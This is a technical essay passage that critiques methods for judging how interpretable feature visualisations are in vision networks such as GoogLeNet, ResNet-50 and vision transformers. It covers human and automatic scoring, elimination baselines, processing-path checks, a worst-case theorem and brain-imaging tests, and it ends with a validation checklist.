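Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the queries with high and low activation, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of references, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of a query to a set. The formula adds up the evidence for the correct answer, which we can arrange as

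$$d = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the queries with the strongly activating references, and the second compares them with the weakly activating ones. The sigmoid function then turns $d$ into a probability of answering correctly. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

Suppose that the similarities are these:

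| Query | To the strongly activating references | To the weakly activating references |
|---|---|---|
| High activation, $q^+$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Low activation, $q^-$ | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first bracket is 0.2 and the second is 0.1, so $d = 0.3$. The paper's formula multiplies $d$ by a scaling constant of 0.16. With cosine similarities, this could never produce a probability above 0.66, yet the published scores reach 0.99. Dividing $d$ by 0.16 instead gives values in the published range, and a probability of 0.87 in this example.

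Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that even a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks. When 236 new participants tried these units, the results matched the predictions.

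The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Because the researchers used photographs as references, this ranking reflects how easily people could understand the units from dataset examples, not how good each network's synthetic pictures are. Other automatic measures can rank networks differently. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on its measures, which its researchers had also checked against human judgements.

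### Success by elimination

A further problem with all of these scores, human and automatic, is that the right query can sometimes be picked without working out what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the queries, the other query must be the answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the 2023 task on two of its networks, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000). These photographs contain almost no information about what the unit detects, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

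Raw scores from different networks are therefore not comparable. The 2023 study had ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, and measuring each network from its own baseline reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of trials in which people knew the answer | 57.5% | 56.9% |

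The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The last row assumes that people either know the answer or perform at the baseline, so the share of answers they know is their score minus the baseline, divided by a perfect score minus the baseline. This puts the two networks level. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the old ranking, but it does not establish the reverse.

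The automatic score has the same weakness. In the numerical example, if the strongly activating references are equally similar to both queries, the first bracket is zero, but the second still contributes 0.1. The probability is then 0.65, even without any information about what activates the unit.

Elimination could also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures, since a query is probably easier to match to weakly activating photographs than to their synthetic counterparts. But it cannot explain all of it, because photographs still led by nine points in the 2020 experiment with a single strongly activating reference, where participants had no weakly activating references to eliminate with. With nine references of each kind, the lead was 19 points.

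### Where a feature fires and what it is

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that give people no wrong option to rule out. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text.

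The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each network. For each of the same 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to each network's classification. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and nine heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs.

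In the first task, which measures what the researchers call localizability, participants clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. The program compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the fraction with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

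For example, if 70% of pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a value higher than 94% of the others scores 0.9, and a click on one with a value higher than 35% of them scores 0.25.

A click on an average pixel always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. But random clicks score $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.40 in this example and lower when the activity is confined to a smaller area. The common scale is therefore only approximate. The researchers also don't report a version of this task with uninformative explanations, even though people may well click on the main object whatever the feature is.

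The second task measures semanticity. Participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility measures the CLIP similarity between the description and crops from the nine photographs, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. These are the median scores for each network:

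| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the first three measures. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although those features came last for localizability and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about people's ratings of how clear a picture seems, including the EnergyDPS ratings.

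The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another attribution method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The photographs and the method for choosing features were also based on ImageNet classification, which may favour networks trained on labelled images. The CLIP-based plausibility results were more robust. With each of six other image-text models in place of CLIP, ViT-B still beat the four foundation models and SigLIP still came last.

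### What predicted the scores

The best predictor was locality, meaning how strongly a feature's activity concentrates on a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all pixels of a heatmap are equal and 1 when a single pixel has all the activity. Across the six networks, locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. A small bright region gives people something definite to point at and name, which may explain these correlations. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

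Some of the correlation with localizability may come from the experiment's design, because the same method produced the heatmaps used to measure locality, those shown to participants, and those used to judge whether a click was right. The scoring formula does not explain the correlation, since it gives lower scores when activity is concentrated. A click on a pixel more active than 95% of pixels scores 0.95 if half the pixels are below average, but only 0.75 if 90% are.

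Scores were also higher for networks that group things into the same broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset of human judgements, but between 0.6 and 0.71 on another, where they were not significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

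Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. Their evidence is weak, because with only six networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to the −0.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks. The results are at least as consistent with a moderate trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as with no relationship.

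The study does not isolate what the synthetic pictures contribute, because every participant saw the MACO picture, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Participants might have scored just as well with the photographs and heatmaps alone. The mixed condition of 2021 comes closer, but its four synthetic pictures replaced four of the nine photographs, so losing those photographs could have cancelled out any benefit from the synthetic pictures.

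### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test would give synthetic pictures a chance to do what their supporters say they do best, and would compare them with photographs on equal terms:

1. Sample units at random from several layers of several networks, and include both channels and SAE features.
2. Make the synthetic pictures by a fixed rule, with a method suited to each network, and discard none for being hard to read.
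3. For each unit, find two things that often appear together in its top photographs, such as a bird and a branch. Edit new photographs to remove one and keep the other, and measure the unit's activation on each version.
4. Ask participants which version activates the unit more. Include units that respond to the bird, to the branch and to both, so that nobody can succeed by always choosing the main object.
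5. Assign each participant to one of five conditions: no references, uninformative photographs, nine informative photographs, the same nine plus four synthetic pictures, or the same nine plus four more photographs.
6. Leave out the weakly activating references, or measure separately for each network how well people do by elimination.
7. Repeat the test with photographs that activate the unit less strongly, such as those at the 99th and 95th percentiles.
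8. Fix the practice trials, attention checks and analysis before collecting any data.

The comparison between the last two conditions in step 5 matters most. If four synthetic pictures help more than four extra photographs, they contain something that the photographs lack. Participants should see only natural-looking edits, so the test also covers the inputs that Borowski and colleagues care about. A separate test is needed to find out whether the network processes synthetic pictures along the same internal paths as photographs.

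These tests need a large sample of units. For their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect a difference of ten percentage points reliably. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many (roughly 340), although testing the same units in every condition would reduce this number. With a fixed budget, it is better to add units than to collect more answers about each one. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that running one trial on each of ten images per unit gave a less precise estimate of a network's average than collecting full data on 60 of their 80 units.

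## Testing whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

An optimised picture can get a high class score by activating hidden units that photographs of the class barely activate. Suppose a "cat" logit is the sum of the activations of a fur unit and a speckle unit. A photograph of a cat might activate them at 6 and 0, for a score of 6, and an optimised picture at 1 and 20, for a score of 21. Someone who studies the picture learns mostly about the speckle unit, which plays no part when the network recognises a real cat. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues checked GoogLeNet for this problem by comparing its hidden activations on optimised pictures with those on photographs.

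### The processing-path check

They tested pictures of classes, because we know what a class output ought to respond to, while the meaning of a hidden channel is itself in doubt. For each layer, the check works as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for a photograph of a class and for an optimised picture of the same class.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of activations, and average it over many such pairs.
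3. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class. This shows how much similarity a good picture could be expected to reach.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from different classes. This shows how much similarity any two unrelated images have.
5. Rescale the result from step 2 so that 0 means "as similar as different classes" and 1 means "as similar as the same class":

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{picture}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}.$$

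For example, if a layer's average correlations are 0.35 for the pictures, 0.5 for the same class and 0.3 for different classes, the score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.25.

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the activations. The lists (9, 4, 1) and (900, 5, 2) correlate perfectly, so activating the right units far too strongly doesn't lower a picture's correlation. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

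A full comparison of the ImageNet validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. The researchers therefore drew ten classes at random, made ten pictures of each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out images that the network misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, where a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a picture of the "cat" class as to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

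### What a low score means

To test whether any unusual image would fail, the researchers recomputed both baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are noticeably less accurate on it. NINCO contains only classes that are not in ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from either dataset were much more alike inside the network than ImageNet photographs and optimised pictures were. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the failure, although optimised pictures may simply be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

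The low scores in the earliest layers matter least, because a picture of a cat may reasonably have different edges and colours from a photograph. The rescaling is also unstable wherever the two baselines are nearly equal. With baselines of 0.31 and 0.29, a change of 0.02 in the picture's correlation moves its score from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped the few layers with a gap below 0.01. Low scores in the middle layers matter more, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described detectors for patterns and object parts there, and a useful picture of a cat ought to activate the same detectors as a photograph.

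The rise near the output, however, is only weak evidence that the network treats the pictures like photographs. The logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so an optimiser can hardly raise it without activating the channels that contribute to it. Those channels may still get their input from quite different units in earlier layers than they would for a photograph.

A more basic objection is that the check measures resemblance to photographs, whereas supporters of optimisation want pictures that leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a unit's response. If most photographs of a bird include branches, two of them will share activations for branches. A picture that shows only the bird lacks this similarity and scores lower, even though it isolates the cause as intended. Geirhos and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. If a unit responds to grass and its picture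 shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture passes, and the viewer wrongly concludes that the unit detects cows. They therefore regard a pass as necessary but not sufficient, though the objection about branches suggests that it may not always be necessary.

The correlation also compares activations position by position. Optimised class pictures often repeat a pattern all over the image, so their layout can lower the correlation even when they contain the right parts. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the failure comes from layout. Weighting each channel by its attribution to the class would solve much of the problem of branches.

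The experiment also covered only ten class outputs of one network, while most published pictures show hidden channels, and the researchers say that other networks might give different results. Their stated default was 512 optimisation steps, a fifth of the number in the 2017 recipe, and longer runs change the fine detail. Even with these limits, it is fair to conclude that the pictures they tested are a poor guide to the intermediate steps by which GoogLeNet recognises a photograph. The pictures may still show patterns that raise the class score.

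### Repeating the check on newer methods

*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check on its own method, which edits photographs. Conventional feature visualisations again did badly, but the accentuated photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another.

That sounds impossible if similarity between photographs is an upper limit, but a small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to its class and a pattern of its own, and that the two are independent and vary equally across units. Two photographs then have a correlation of

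$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

If we double the class pattern in one of them, its correlation with an ordinary photograph becomes

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.63.$$

The altered image is more typical of its class than a real photograph is, so a score above 1 may be a sign of exaggeration and isn't evidence of extra realism.

The method's objective also helps it pass this check, because it penalises distance between the image's hidden activations and those of the original photograph. When the researchers removed the penalty, the images behaved more like ordinary feature visualisations, even though they still started from photographs. Much of the success therefore comes from the penalty. The penalty does not entirely guarantee the result, because the researchers recommend applying it in an early layer, which leaves the later layers free to differ. A very heavy penalty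 gave excellent scores in early layers and worse ones in later layers.

A picture can score highly and still give a wrong explanation. When the researchers strengthened "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like details appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore recommend showing an accentuation only where attribution indicates that the feature was already present.

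The problem of circularity is greater for *VITAL*, because its main objective is to match the hidden activations of real photographs. A fair check of its pictures would use photographs that were not among its references, and layers that it did not match. *VITAL* reports that for ResNet50, matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality class pictures, which leaves the blocks in between for testing.

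### Why a peak says little about the rest of a function

A better optimiser or prior might produce pictures that pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any picture of a unit's strongest stimulus could be guaranteed to show how the unit behaves on other inputs.

They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They assume that optimisation works perfectly, so the viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. The viewer then uses any rule to predict $f(x)$ for new images. The pictures count as reliable for a family of functions if some rule is guaranteed to predict well for every function in it.

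The simplest case has a single number as input. Let $x$ be the amount of fur in an image, from none (0) to full (1), and consider two units:

| Amount of fur, $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, $\max(0,\,2x-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B, $\min(1,\,2x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, no fur gives the lowest activation and full fur the highest, so the viewer can receive the same pictures for either unit. (The flat stretches contain ties, but a tiny slope would remove them without affecting the argument.) At $x = 0.5$, unit A has an activation of 0 and unit B has an activation of 1. A viewer who guesses 0.5 without seeing the pictures is off by 0.5 for either unit. Seeing the pictures can't guarantee a smaller error, because any other prediction is further off for one of the units.

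The general theorem has the same form. Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. For most families of functions, and for any rule of prediction, every $f$ has a counterpart in the same family with the same pictures on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network does not help, because a small network with rectifiers can compute both A and B. These are the results for the main families:

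| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation? | Can they tell whether an activation is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as pixels brighten | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
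| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range for convex functions, which never rise above a straight line between two of their points.

A limit on the slope rules out sudden changes. Units A and B both have slopes of 2. If we knew that the slope never exceeded 1.2, the activation of a unit that rises from 0 to 1 would have to be between 0.4 and 0.6 at $x = 0.5$, so we could infer it from the pictures to within 0.1. Ordinary image classifiers have no such low limit, since tiny adversarial changes to an image can drastically change their outputs.

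It may seem surprising that the pictures fail even for a linear unit with two inputs. Take two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and these units:

$$f_1 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,(1-x_2), \qquad f_2 = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,(1-x_2).$$

Both units activate most when pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, and least when the colours are swapped. The first unit mostly responds to a bright pixel 1, and the second to a dark pixel 2. If both pixels are white, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. The optimiser pushes every pixel to its limit, so the pictures show the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

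Here a regulariser makes the picture more informative. If we measure brightness from mid-grey and subtract the sum of the squared pixel values from the objective, the best image becomes (0.45, −0.05) for the first unit and (0.05, −0.45) for the second, each proportional to that unit's weights. *Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges that regularisation could make predictions reliable for linear units. For deeper units, no penalty of this kind shows what happens between the peaks.

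The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every unit has a possible counterpart that would mislead us, but not how often training produces one. The researchers argue that the counterexamples are simple enough for training to learn, and leave their frequency as an open problem. The theorem also counts an error on any possible image, including noise that nobody would show the network. It is therefore compatible with people's above-chance scores with synthetic pictures, because a viewer's assumptions about a unit can be right without being guaranteed to be.

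*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found behaviour like that of the invented units in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The experiment used 12 of the network's class outputs and ten strongly activating photographs for each. A search found images fairly close to the photograph that silenced the output, and others with very different pixels that kept the activation just as high. Searches that began from optimised pictures gave similar results. Knowing one image at or near a peak therefore gave little information about which nearby images would activate the unit, even in a network trained for stability.

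### Pictures as hypotheses

The most common reply is that nobody should rely on the pictures alone. The founding article of 2017 already gave this warning, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network and other methods to confirm what they suggest. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the viewer has no other information about the unit. For example, one photograph in which fur fills half the frame would be enough to tell unit A from unit B.

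As additional evidence, a unit's top ten photographs have the same weakness as an optimised picture, because two units can share the same top ten and respond differently to every other photograph. Photographs that activate the unit moderately or not at all are more useful. The weights feeding into the unit can show which earlier features it combines, as they did for the curve detectors. Interventions test a prediction directly, as when Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a whale.

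This reply is sound, but it limits what a picture can establish. If a later test provides all the confirmation, the picture was useful only if it gave the researcher an idea they would not otherwise have tested. The baseball is a good example, but it is harder to say how many similar discoveries people would miss if they looked only at photographs.

Another reply is to build networks whose units belong to one of the more favourable families. A network with gentler slopes or more nearly linear units would leave less room for unexpected behaviour between the peaks. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this idea on 84 GoogLeNet units for which earlier studies had measured how well people could predict the activations. For each unit, the researchers started from 20 strongly activating photographs, followed the gradient uphill, and measured how sharply it changed direction. Units with straighter paths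 at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores. But a measure of how far the whole path departed from a straight line was unrelated to the scores (a correlation of 0.02). The researchers call this very preliminary evidence. The test also compared units within an ordinary network, so it doesn't show that training for linearity would help, or how much it would reduce accuracy.

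Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its pictures are misleading while its accuracy barely changes. Pictures are therefore a poor basis for auditing a network that somebody else trained.

### Evidence from brain models

Neuroscientists face a similar question when they optimise an image for a model of the brain, but they can show the image to a person and measure the response.

Bladon and Bent optimised images for seven regions of the visual cortex. The fourfold response they reported for the face region comes from predicted activations of 0.339 for the optimised image and 0.080 for the photograph. The exact ratio means little because the model expresses activation as a distance from the average, so the ratio depends on where zero lies. It is about 3.6 when measured from the response to random noise. The comparison also used only one photograph, and a search through many faces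 might have found one with a much higher predicted activation. The colour version of the optimised image had an extra layer of fine texture that the researchers regard as adversarial.

They also recorded how strongly each image activated the other six regions, a test that researchers could easily apply to classifiers. The image optimised for V3, an early visual area, had a predicted activation of 0.179 there and 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4. The image for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2. This happened even though the objective subtracted the average activation of the rest of the cortex. Without this test, the images could be mistaken for pictures of what V2 and V3 specifically respond to.

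All of these numbers are predictions from a model that learned from people watching natural videos. The model may be wrong about images unlike those videos, and an optimiser is likely to find images it gets wrong. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested optimised images on real brains. They fitted a linear model from the activations of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, to the brain scans of people watching film clips. They then optimised images for five brain regions, using Fourier coefficients and random transformations, and showed the images to people in a scanner.

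In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in the face, body and scene regions for one participant, but only in the face region for the other. The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these to four other people. The face region, the body region and V3 responded significantly more to their own images.

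These results are encouraging because the optimiser had no access to the participants' brains. Patterns that exploited only the quirks of Inception V3 should not have affected the predicted brain regions. However, the researchers compared optimised images with one another and not with photographs, so we don't know whether real faces would have produced a weaker or stronger response. A scan also averages over many nerve cells, so the face region can respond strongly to both an optimised image and a photograph even if different cells are active in each case. The processing-path check addresses the same uncertainty in a classifier.

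### A checklist

The following checks start with the one that takes the least effort. It helps to first write down in one sentence what the picture suggests, such as "this unit responds to fur, with or without eyes".

1. Repeat the optimisation from several random starts and with at least one other prior. Discard any detail that does not recur.
2. Measure how strongly the picture activates the other units in the layer. If several respond more strongly than the target relative to their usual range, the picture is not specific to it.
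3. Collect photographs from the whole range of the unit's activations, including low ones, and predict from the sentence which will activate it more. Use photographs that played no part in making the picture.
4. Edit the pattern out of photographs that activate the unit, and add it to photographs that don't. The activation should fall in the former and rise in the latter. Compare each edit with one of similar size that leaves the pattern alone.
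5. Compare hidden activations on the picture and on photographs, layer by layer, with both baselines. If the method used hidden activations to make the picture, test layers that it did not use.
6. Where the weights are readable, check that the unit's strongest inputs fit the sentence.
7. For any decision with serious consequences, find out who trained the network and whether anyone could have altered it since.

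No published threshold separates a pass from a failure on these checks, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results. The verdict then depends on which of them the picture fails:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The pattern does not recur in check 1 | Reject the picture as an artefact of the optimisation |
| Predictions fail in check 3, and edits have no effect in check 4 | Reject the sentence as an account of how the unit treats photographs |
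| Predictions succeed, but edits have no effect | The pattern accompanies the cause, so look for something else in the same photographs |
| Edits work, but predictions often fail | The pattern is one cause among several, so look for others |
| Predictions and edits both succeed, but check 5 fails | Accept the sentence, but do not use the picture to explain the layers below |
| Predictions, edits and check 5 all succeed | Accept the sentence for photographs like those tested |
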